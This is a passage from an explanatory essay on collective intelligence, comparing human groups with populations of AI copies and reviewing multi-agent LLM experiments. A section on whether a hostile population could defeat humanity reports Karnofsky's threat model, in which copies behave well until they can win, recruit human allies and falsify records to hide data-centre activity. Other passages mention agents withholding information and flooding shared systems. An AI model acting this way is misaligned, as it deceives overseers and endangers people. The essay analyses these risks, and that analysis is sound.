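Later studies questioned both the explanation and the factor itself. *The Insensitive Ruins It All* (2016) found that the social sensitivity of a group's least sensitive member predicted the group's score, but the members' average sensitivity did not. In that respect, cooperation resembled a conjunctive task. Bates and Gupta (2017) tested 312 people and found that the members' own intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and again found a general factor. The way a group worked together predicted this factor better than the members' individual skill did.

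Whichever side is right, c only ranks groups against one another, so a high score doesn't show that five people outperform one very able person, or that groups become more capable as they grow.

### One champion against thousands

In 1999, the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against a "World Team" that anyone could join. Kasparov moved every other day, and the team had 18 hours to vote on its reply. More than three million people from over 75 countries visited the website, according to its host, Microsoft (1999).

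Far fewer people took an active part. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, put the number of voters at about 5,000 and say that 90% to 95% of them saw only the moves recommended by four coaches, aged 14 to 19. A core of 10 to 20 people regularly analyzed the game on an online bulletin board. Marko was the team's volunteer editor.

The team found at least one idea that impressed Kasparov, who called it "a great move". At move 10, the 15-year-old coach Irina Krush recommended a new queen move that she had discovered while studying positions on a pocket chess set. Two strong Russian grandmasters independently endorsed it, and it narrowly won the vote (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*).

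Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, but the game was close. Later analysis suggested that the World Team could have drawn as late as move 54. The move it chose instead let Kasparov force a win, but only through a sequence so long that he didn't find it in his analysis straight after the game.

Several votes had gone wrong by then. At move 51, an inferior move won narrowly, and some people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. One team member later demonstrated the problem by casting 5% of the votes for one move himself. At move 52, two coaches disagreed with the bulletin board's choice, and the voters followed the coaches. At move 58, an email delay kept Krush's recommendation off the website, and the voters picked a move that the analysts knew would lose quickly. The team would probably have lost without the delay. In *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World*, Regan accepted, after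 an exhaustive computer analysis of the endgame, that Kasparov would have won against Krush's move too.

Finding a good chess move is largely a disjunctive task, so a few strong analysts could supply most of the good moves. The thousands of other voters added little analysis, and they weakened the team when they overruled its experts. Even so, the team came far closer to beating Kasparov than most of its members could have alone. This was only one game, Kasparov had the small advantage of moving first, and both sides used computers.

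### Knowledge that nobody has in full

A whole society has the same difficulty in using what its members know. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much of the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among individuals. A shipper, for example, makes a living from knowing which ships are about to sail half empty. A central planner couldn't gather all such facts before they went out of date. The philosopher Michael Polanyi later emphasised that people can't put some of their knowledge into words. For instance, someone who can ride a bicycle usually can't explain how they keep their balance.

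Markets make use of scattered knowledge without collecting it in one place. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce because a source of supply has disappeared or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin, although few of them know why. A single number replaces a vast number of messages. But prices leave out harms that nobody pays for, such as pollution, and a high price for tin doesn't show a manufacturer how to manage without it.

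Specialisation lets a society use far more knowledge than one brain can hold. AI Impacts cites *I, Pencil*, an essay about the many separate skills needed to make a pencil. AI Impacts (2022) also points out that no single brain can do every job at a human level, although the whole population can.

Writing and teaching preserve this knowledge after the people who discovered it have died. In *Innovation in the Collective Brain* (2016), Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue that most inventions come from recombining existing ideas, often by luck or mistake, and depend less on lone geniuses. On their account, a society invents more if more people exchange ideas, copy one another accurately and try different things. In an earlier experiment they ran with two colleagues, participants learned to edit an image by studying previous participants' work, then passed on their own. Over ten rounds,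 skill improved when each learner could study five predecessors, but not when they could study only one.

The historical evidence is more disputed. Henrich (2004) argued that Tasmanians lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia, because too few people remained to maintain difficult skills. Vaesen and colleagues (2016) replied that the archaeological and anthropological evidence does not show that population size drives such changes.

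### Common interests that nobody acts on

People may also know what would benefit them all and still not do it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to neglect their common interests because members share the benefits whether or not they contribute.

Suppose each contribution costs $100 and produces $1,000 of benefits, which the group shares equally. In a group of five, a contributor gets back $200, for a profit of $100. In a group of 1,000, a contributor gets back $1 and loses $99. Everyone would be $900 better off if they all contributed, but nobody in the larger group has a selfish reason to. Olson thought large groups could overcome this through compulsion, such as taxes, or through rewards that only contributors receive.

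The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities sometimes find their own solutions. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described about 100 fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who had been fighting over the best places to fish. They agreed on a list of sites, drew lots for starting positions and moved along by one site each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The rule was easy to enforce because anyone who took the wrong site would meet the fisher whose turn it was.

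Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, monitoring by people accountable to the users, and penalties that started small. She also described communities that failed. Her study covered only resources shared by 50 to 15,000 people, so it is weak evidence about cooperation among billions. Governments have occasionally cooperated on that scale, most notably by phasing out the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. They have done much less about greenhouse gases, which are harder to replace.

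### What a machine population would have to beat

Humanity can do far more than any individual. For example, nobody could make a modern computer chip alone from raw materials, even in a lifetime. But eight billion people could do far more than they do now if they could share everything they know and never worked against one another. A population of machines could therefore outperform humanity without having more members or more intelligent ones, if they shared much more of their knowledge and worked against one another much less.

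Beating an equal number of badly organised people would be much easier. Most groups in the experiments by Hu and colleagues did worse than their best member, so machines might win even if they cooperated very little. A large company, with its specialists and established procedures, would be harder to beat. To beat humanity as a whole, the machines would also have to match the skills that people have never written down.

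## How would a population of copies differ from the same number of people?

Copies could share skills and records more easily than the same number of people, but they would also tend to make the same mistakes. Writers have paid more attention to the advantages. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) each list several, and later work has mostly developed the same few. Some of these works discuss emulations of human brains, and others discuss trained AI models. Like a person, an emulation would learn from experience, get tired and perhaps fear deletion, so an argument about one kind of copy may not hold for the other.

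### A skill learned once

Each new surgeon needs more than a decade of training, but software can be trained once and then copied. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers, each as good as its most celebrated human engineers. Because the company could spread the cost of training over all of them, it could afford to give each one more expertise than a person has time to acquire. It could also copy a whole team that had worked well together and assign the copies to a thousand projects.

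Patel thinks copying would change how companies compete. A successful company can't reproduce itself today, because it consists of particular people, and a new branch doesn't inherit their habits and knowledge. A company made of software could copy everything, so the best-run ones would multiply.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed using copies to improve training. An operator could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test all the copies, make the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest.

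All of this requires a system with skills that are worth copying and are stored in the file being copied. Part of an engineer's value comes from knowing one company's products and colleagues, and a copy that started work at another company would have to learn new ones.

### Exact records

A copy can hand over a complete log of what it read, what it did and what happened next, whereas people who leave a job take most of what they know with them. Bostrom imagined a billion copies that regularly synchronised their databases, so that each would know whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) expects owners to copy any generally intelligent system many times to get more work from it, and to connect the copies if their work produces new knowledge.

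Patel's version has a central AI, which he calls "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Pichai sees only filtered reports of what his company does, whereas mega-Sundar would send out specialised copies of itself and absorb what each one learned. Patel expects the copies to exchange their internal representations directly instead of translating them into words, which he thinks would almost eliminate misunderstanding. He labels the essay speculation and says he is "25% sure" that it roughly describes how such companies will work.

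### Starting and stopping at will

An operator can run copies for much shorter periods than an employer can hire people. It can start a thousand copies for a busy hour, then use their chips for something else. Shulman suggested saving an emulation when it was most rested and alert, starting a fresh copy from that saved state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterward. He thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

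Operators of language models already do something similar, since each new conversation normally starts from the same weights. They gain less from it than Shulman's operator would, because a model doesn't get tired or need sleep. They may gain more from running copies faster, although that takes more hardware.

### Copies that want the same thing

Bostrom suggested that members of a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would not neglect their common interests in the way Olson saw in large human groups. Patel similarly expects that AI employees would not pursue their own interests in ways that harm the company.

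Shulman described how a group of copies might stay united. An operator would take one saved emulation and test its loyalties exhaustively, by putting it in staged situations and inspecting its software. Every copy would begin with the loyalties that passed the test. Because different experiences might change those loyalties, each copy would accept deletion after a short time, and a fresh one would replace it. Shulman calls a group whose members will sacrifice themselves this way a superorganism.

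A government could staff an army or a police force with copies of one trusted mind. Rival states could exchange inspectors more safely, because resetting an inspector would erase any secrets it had seen. Shulman's most alarming example is a war in which either side could destroy the other but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. People would regard that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism made of copies could soon replace the ones it lost.

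This requires emulations that accept their own deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Endorsing that view in a survey is easier than acting on it. But a few volunteers might be enough, since any group of copies with even a modest productivity advantage could outbid the others for hardware and multiply.

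Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, has argued that AI systems with identical goals would coordinate so much more easily that far larger organisations would become efficient. Ngo replied that differences in intelligence between systems would probably matter more. He also thought people would resist giving one system all their resources, because they couldn't be sure it was safe and because its controller would in effect become a dictator.

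### Copies make the same mistakes

Averaging a group's judgements helps only with errors that its members don't share. Copies of one model learned from the same data, so they share many of their errors.

Suppose n copies estimate the same quantity and a user averages their answers. Each copy's error has variance v, a measure of how large its errors typically are. The average correlation between two copies' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. When the user adds up the errors, the variance of the total includes v for each copy and r × v for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of copies. Taking the average divides this by n²:

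variance of the average = (n × v + n(n − 1) × r × v) ÷ n² = v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

For m fully independent judges, the variance would be v ÷ m. The two are equal when:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

This m is the effective number of independent minds. The statistician Leslie Kish used the same correction for surveys in 1965, because people in one household tend to give similar answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the correction for AI judges that give numerical scores.

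| Number of copies | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

If the correlation r between copies' errors is 0.3, a million copies count as about 3.3 independent minds, and the typical error of their average is 55% of one copy's. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proves that the effective number can't exceed 1/r. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) apply the formula to repeated answers from one model and show that about 1/r answers get halfway to this limit.

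### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies to averaging judgements, not to dividing up work. If a million copies each translate a different book, they translate a million books, however similar their mistakes are.

Similar mistakes do matter when copies check one another's work. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of missing a fault. If their oversights were independent, two copies would both miss it 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between their oversights, they would both miss it 3.7% of the time.

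With voting, unlike averaging, the correlation between copies doesn't by itself determine how much a group helps. Suppose each copy is right 60% of the time and their correlation r is 0.3. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates such a group as a smaller group of independent voters, and by that method a very large group's majority would be right about 65% of the time. But *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes a case in which all the voters copy one shared vote with probability r and otherwise vote independently. A very large group's majority would then be right 88% of the time, because it would be right 60% of the time when the vote was shared and almost always when the votes were independent.

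Bay and Yearick found another limit on voting. A model's repeated attempts at the same problem were almost independent, but adding attempts only made its most common answer more certain to win. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A single copy has a 30% chance of being right, while a vote among a thousand copies would almost certainly be wrong. But if a program could check the answers, ten copies would have a 97% chance of producing a right one. Large numbers of copies are therefore much more useful for proofs and testable software than for questions whose answers nobody can check. Human groups also do best on tasks where they can recognise a right answer.

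### How similar are language models' mistakes?

Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. For 349 models on another set of about 12,000 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement must come from the questions, because a good test includes tempting wrong answers that would mislead people too.

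Models from the same company tended to agree more. Two closely related Meta models, the nearest thing to copies in the study, gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for company, size and design.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors, r, was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. On two similar tests, the best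 model beat the whole panel.

People scored as more independent than the models on these tests, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8. But the answer key was the majority vote of 100 people. If most people misread a sentence, their shared mistake was scored as correct, and a model that read the sentence correctly was scored as wrong. The comparison therefore probably makes people look more independent than they are.

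*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports an even lower number, with five models giving the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations. That study counted all agreement, including on right answers, so five perfect judges would count as one. The figure is therefore weak evidence of shared mistakes.

Copies of a model tend to produce a narrow range of ideas on open-ended tasks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models for mottos, product descriptions, metaphors and the like. They measured how similar the answers were with a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 meaning a perfect match. When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71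 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argued that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues gave a reference range of 0.1 to 0.2, which came from answers to unrelated requests. But two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and style. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models therefore do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggests.

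Schaeffer and colleagues also noted that nobody had given people the same requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just be reproducing a human habit. The team tried to collect human answers but suspected that AI had written most of them. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of other creative tasks, in which Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers were much more alike than people's.

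### Can different roles make copies think differently?

An operator could try to restore variety by giving each copy a different role, such as lawyer, engineer or sceptic. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five new wordings of the metaphor request on 15 models. The most effective wording described the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and it more than tripled the spread of answers by one measure.

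It did much less to produce new ideas. Among the answers that the researchers could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily have been chance, and more answers were impossible to classify. Kohli found a similar pattern in judgements. With nine judges, changing the prompt or the amount of randomness left the effective number of judges between 2.0 and 2.5, although none of these changes gave each judge a different role.

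Even a real fall in correlation may not make the copies' average judgment more accurate. Suppose the error that copies share has a variance of 3 and the error specific to each copy has a variance of 7, so that r is 0.3. If new roles just make the copies more erratic, the specific variance might rise to 27. Then r falls to 0.1 and the limit on the effective number rises from 3.3 to 10, but only because each copy has become a worse judge. The average of a million copies still has an error variance of about 3, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared error.

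To improve the average, the operator has to reduce the error the copies share, for instance by giving them different sources of information. A copy that had spent a year working with hospital records might detect a mistake that the other copies would all miss. None of these studies tested copies with that much separate experience. Training several models on different data might also help, although Kim and colleagues' results suggest that buying models from different companies isn't enough.

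### Do copies really pool what they learn?

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. If one copy finds that a supplier's figures are wrong, that information is only in the text the copy is working on. The other copies have no access to it unless someone retrains the model or the first copy leaves a written record.

Written records are the easier method, and developers already use them. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running the same model a public bulletin board for sharing findings on mathematics problems. But records take time and computing to read. If a million copies each wrote a 500-token note every day, the notes would total 500 million tokens a day, far more than current models can read at once. If every copy read every note, together they would process 500 trillion tokens a day, about 26 times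 what OpenAI was producing in late 2025. Reading a token costs less than writing one, but the copies would still need summaries and rules about who reads what, as a large company does.

Retraining puts the new knowledge into the weights, so every later copy has it. Patel's example is Tesla, whose self-driving software learns from the records of millions of drivers. That shows pooling can work for one skill with plenty of similar data, but it is harder when copies do many different jobs. The training has to separate useful lessons from mistakes, and a company may not be allowed to put one customer's secrets into a model that also serves that customer's competitors.

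When many agents learn together towards one goal, it is also hard to tell which of them deserve the reward, as *AGIs as collectives* points out. An agent that starts to learn a new skill may disrupt the others at first. This makes the group's results worse, so training discourages the agent from continuing to learn the skill.

Patel's third route, in which copies exchange their internal representations directly, might save a lot of reading. But he suggests that copies may do better to keep using something like words, because compressing a thought into a short message forces the sender to work out what matters.

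### Do copies with the same weights have the same aims?

Two copies of one model may work against each other because their users want different things. For example, one might negotiate for a buyer and the other for a seller. Both could have the same weights and the same instruction, "get the best deal for your client", and still have opposite aims.

Copies may also behave differently depending on their situation. Amodei writes that models are known to show different personalities in different circumstances, which is one reason tests may miss a problem. He also expects operators to retrain some groups of copies for particular tasks, which would make them less alike. Donald Hobson, commenting on Ngo's essay, listed nine degrees of similarity, from systems identical in every bit to ones with different designs. Copies with the same weights but different memories rank fairly high in similarity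 on his list.

Shulman's method of deleting copies before their loyalties drift also deletes what they have learned, apart from whatever they wrote down. A population that keeps its members' experience has to accept some risk that their aims will diverge, but constantly resetting them removes much of the variety that could have corrected the population's mistakes.

### Could a hostile population defeat humanity?

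In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers what would happen if AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinated to overthrow humanity, leaving aside why they would want to. He starts with several hundred million copies, a number that depends on a training run far larger than any so far. These copies could earn money, rent more computers and find more efficient ways to run themselves, until there were billions of them. Karnofsky argues that a population about as large as humanity, with human skills and hostile aims, would threaten civilisation even if none of its members were superhuman.

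Karnofsky argues that people might not switch off the computers in time, because the copies would behave well until they had a real chance of winning, while their owners put them in charge of more and more. Meanwhile, the copies might recruit human allies to rent servers, or falsify a company's records so that its data centre seemed to be doing normal work. Once they had somewhere safe to operate, they could develop weapons or take over existing ones. He doesn't think a balance of power between companies or countries would help if the AI systems on every side cooperated. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions have them too and can still turn into open fighting very quickly.

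The argument depends heavily on the copies coordinating. Copies working for thousands of employers would have to find one another, agree on a plan and keep it secret from any copies that remained loyal. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that a group is likely to pursue goals less single-mindedly than one equally capable system would, because its members may want different things. It also suggests that competition among them could push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour. Having the same weights could help the copies predict one another, but it would also help their opponents, since a weakness found in one copy would probably exist in all.

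The number of copies is also a poor measure of their strength. Hundreds of millions of new workers would need tasks, supervision and equipment, and weapons take time to build and test. Rival governments would probably be competing for the chips and data centres long before the population grew that large. These obstacles would slow a takeover but might not prevent one, and a much smaller group might be enough if it controlled important weapons or infrastructure.

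Amodei agrees that a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but he disagrees with people who think training will inevitably make AI systems seek power. He thinks they wrongly assume that a model pursues one coherent goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers have found a wide range of humanlike motives in its models. He still considers the danger real, because some of the strange behaviour that training produces could be persistent and destructive. If that behaviour came from the weights, it could appear in millions of copies at once.

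### Intelligence outside the brain

The AI researcher François Chollet raised a more basic objection to counting minds in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), where he argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. A person who grew up without language, books or teachers would achieve very little, however good their brain. Scientists depend on instruments, libraries and colleagues, and no individual has ever designed a mind more intelligent than their own. Chollet was mainly arguing against the idea of a single AI that rapidly improves itself, but his objection also applies to a large population of machines, because adding brains doesn't automatically add the institutions and accumulated knowledge that make brains productive.

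Copies of a language model would start with much of civilisation's recorded knowledge, because the model learns from an enormous amount of human writing. They would have less of the knowledge that people have never written down, and they wouldn't automatically get laboratories, factories or people's trust. Their owners could provide some of these, in which case the machines would be extending human civilisation instead of competing with it from outside.

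*AGIs as collectives* starts from a similar view of human intelligence but reaches a more worrying conclusion. It argues that humans became dangerous to chimpanzees because millions of them built up a culture together, not because any one human was very intelligent, and that a population of AI systems might become dangerous to us in the same way. Patel likewise expects large AI companies to invent quickly, and cites Henrich's work on collective brains. But in Henrich's account, invention also depends on people trying different things. A million copies could pass on a discovery without losing a detail, but if they all approached a problem in the same way, they might make fewer discoveries than a million people would.

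## What happens when AI agents are run in groups?

Groups of AI agents do better than single agents on some tasks and worse on others, and the results also depend on what researchers hold fixed. Some researchers give a group the same total computing as a single agent, which tests whether dividing the computing among several agents helps. Others give the group the same deadline, so a thousand agents may use a thousand times as much computing as one. This second comparison is closer to the price argument, in which more money buys more machines.

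### Splitting a fixed budget

The main experiment with a fixed computing budget comes from a team at Google and MIT. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of group:

- In an independent group, the agents work without communicating, and the system joins their answers together at the end.
- In a centralised group, one agent hands out the work and combines the results.
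- In a decentralised group, the agents talk to one another directly and try to agree.
- A hybrid group has a coordinating agent, but the other agents can also talk among themselves.

The team used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The first version of the study covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The latest version, published as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), adds two benchmarks and covers 260 combinations. Groups in the main experiment had up to four agents, which together got the same token budget as a single agent, about 4,800 tokens per attempt.

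The last two columns of the table show how a group's success rate compared with the single agent's. The +81% for financial analysis, for example, is a rise from 35% to 63%.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent's success rate | Independent group | Centralised group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on websites | 32% | −35% | 0% |
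| Terminal-Bench | running a computer by typed commands | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| WorkBench | office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| PlanCraft | making objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Decentralised groups did best at web searches (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). The average change across all the benchmarks and kinds of group was −0.3%.

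Financial analysis suits a group because it divides easily. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third studies its operations. Minecraft tasks are mostly sequential, so by Amdahl's argument extra agents help little. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks on a grid and crafted the wall. A centralised group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed its own agent.

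Communication between agents also used up the token budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised group 28 and a hybrid group 44. A budget of 4,800 tokens therefore allows about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the hybrid group. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the researchers' formula predicts 157 turns for a group of ten. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in groups of seven, while centralised groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro improved little beyond five agents.

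But these token budgets were tiny. At the rate GPT-5 uses tokens on METR's software tasks, 4,800 tokens would cover work that takes a person at most three minutes. Agents on a long project can use far more tokens to think between messages, so coordination may take a much smaller share of their effort.

### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks. A group then has fewer failures to correct and is more likely to spoil a result that a single agent would have got right. On the three benchmarks where single agents averaged more than 45%, 11 of the 12 group averages were below the single agent's. On the two benchmarks added later, the rule correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

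The 45% threshold is less certain than this record suggests. The team calculated it by dividing one estimated effect by another, and one of these, the effect of adding agents, could be zero or negative. The later benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, so their results are typically uncertain by 20 percentage points either way. There are also exceptions. For example, decentralised groups did better than a single agent at office tasks, even though the single agent already succeeded at 63% of them. The published version calls the threshold a practical rule for choosing an arrangement, not a universal principle.

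Other findings weakened as the study grew. Google's summary of the first version, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), reported a formula that explained 51% of the variation in performance. With six benchmarks, the formula explains 37%, although it still predicts the best arrangement in 87% of cases kept aside for testing. The claim that groups struggle more on tasks with many tools is now statistically significant after one correction but not after another.

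If the threshold holds, better models will make small groups less useful for today's tasks, at least at a fixed budget. But people would probably give better models harder tasks, and a single agent might again fail at those more than half the time.

### How much do groups multiply mistakes?

According to Google's summary, independent groups amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised groups 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra computing work comes from failures of coordination, not how many more wrong answers the groups give. Single agents failed at 53% of tasks and independent groups at 63%, about 1.2 times as many.

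Checking reduced some kinds of mistake. In the three kinds of group where agents could challenge one another or a coordinator reviewed their work, factual errors fell by an average of 23%. Groups of agents working independently made slightly more factual errors than single agents. Inspection therefore seems to matter for agents, as it does on an assembly line, but when the number of tokens is fixed, it leaves fewer for the work itself.

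### Trying the same problem many times

Independent agents are more useful when they all attempt the same problem and someone can recognise a right answer. Researchers call this repeated sampling. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With a 10% chance per attempt, 20 attempts give 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

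Real results fall short of this because some problems are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving half the problems in a set and no chance of solving the rest. Its average is still 10%, but 20 attempts at each problem would solve only 49% of the set, and no number of attempts would solve more than half. Attempts may also share a mistaken approach, so that later ones add less than the formula implies.

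The value of repeated sampling also depends on how reliably answers can be checked. A program that verifies formal proofs almost never accepts a bad one, so repeated sampling is useful even if only one attempt in a million succeeds. Ordinary software tests are less reliable. If one answer in 1,000 is right and the test wrongly passes one bad answer in 100, about ten bad answers pass for every good one. Without any check, extra attempts soon stop helping, as Bay and Yearick found with voting.

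Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares how well independent and cooperating agents find security flaws in software. The researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum, identical instructions and 15 open-source projects to search. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the cooperating agents found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a part of the code, found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens.

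The cooperating agents therefore found about three times as many flaws per token. But roughly half of those flaws were outside the core code, where the independent agents had to search, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient. Much of the advantage may have come from letting the cooperating agents choose where to search. These agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so it could be worth using both. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since 45 cooperating copies of Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

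### Agents that depend on one another

An agent that misses a security flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work, but programmers building one product together have to make their code fit together. *CooperBench*, a test of cooperation between coding agents, found that their success rate fell by an average of 30% when they worked together instead of alone. The agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke their commitments and misjudged what the others were planning. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) also found that models that do well alone often do much worse when they collaborate.

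Anthropic asked larger groups, of 10 to 80 agents, to build an online fantasy game in 12 hours. People supplied the goal and, in some versions, a list of roles or a chief executive. The games were bad in every version, and these structures made little difference. Eighty copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, both worked on shared files and completed most of its changes.

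Another of Anthropic's experiments tested whether agents could pool what they knew. Groups of four chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were divided among them. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups using other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Having the same weights did not ensure that agents shared information, even in groups of four that could talk freely.

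More capable models are not always better at cooperating. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models instructed to maximise their group's total revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it, and small rewards for sharing helped them. Explicit rules about communication roughly doubled the performance of models that shared readily but were not very capable.

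Nearly identical agents can also neglect a common interest, much as Olson expected large human groups to do. When Anthropic's agents shared a computer system and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A communication channel might have prevented this, but the result is evidence against the idea that copies will cooperate simply because they are alike.

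### Hundreds of agents with the same deadline

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of larger groups. The team, at Microsoft Research, gave agents six hours to recreate existing programs without internet access. Every agent used GPT-5.6 Sol and had the same instructions, and no person or agent was in charge. Each agent announced a piece of work, did it, tested it and merged it into the shared program. Agents kept track of what the others were doing through a message system and a searchable set of notes.

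The team used the five hardest programs in a benchmark of 200 and scored each attempt by the share of tests the new program passed. It ran up to 1,024 agents on one of the five, the document converter pandoc.

| Agents | Tests passed, average of five programs | Tests passed, pandoc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.1% |

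Each increase in the number of agents improved results, which the small-group experiments gave little reason to expect. But the gains shrank on pandoc, where each doubling added an average of 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. Larger groups were also faster, though not in proportion to their size. In half-hourly checks on pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30% of the tests by 30 minutes and eight agents by 90 minutes, so 16 times as many agents worked about three times as fast.

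The experiment gives each group the same amount of time but not the same amount of computing, so it can't show whether a large group uses computing efficiently. A single agent would have to work for 256 days to get as many agent-hours as 1,024 agents get in six hours. The experiment also doesn't compare the group with 1,024 agents working separately, so some of the gain could come from extra attempts instead of cooperation. The records do show an unplanned division of labour. In the group of 128, some agents chose reviewers with relevant experience, and in the group of 1,024, several specialised in merging other agents' work.

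Coding agents can also perform better in smaller groups if their software handles conflicts between their changes well. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system that resolves these conflicts as they arise rather than at the end. Raising the maximum number of agents from two to eight increased the share of tests passed from 38% to 70%, and the cost rose in proportion to the number of agents.

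Extra agents don't help when there is too little for them to do. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), groups of 64 and 256 agents produced work of about equal quality, and about 45% of the agents in the larger group chose to do nothing. The 64 agents already scored 0.96 for quality, which left little room for improvement. The agents also ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a much weaker model than those in the Microsoft experiment.

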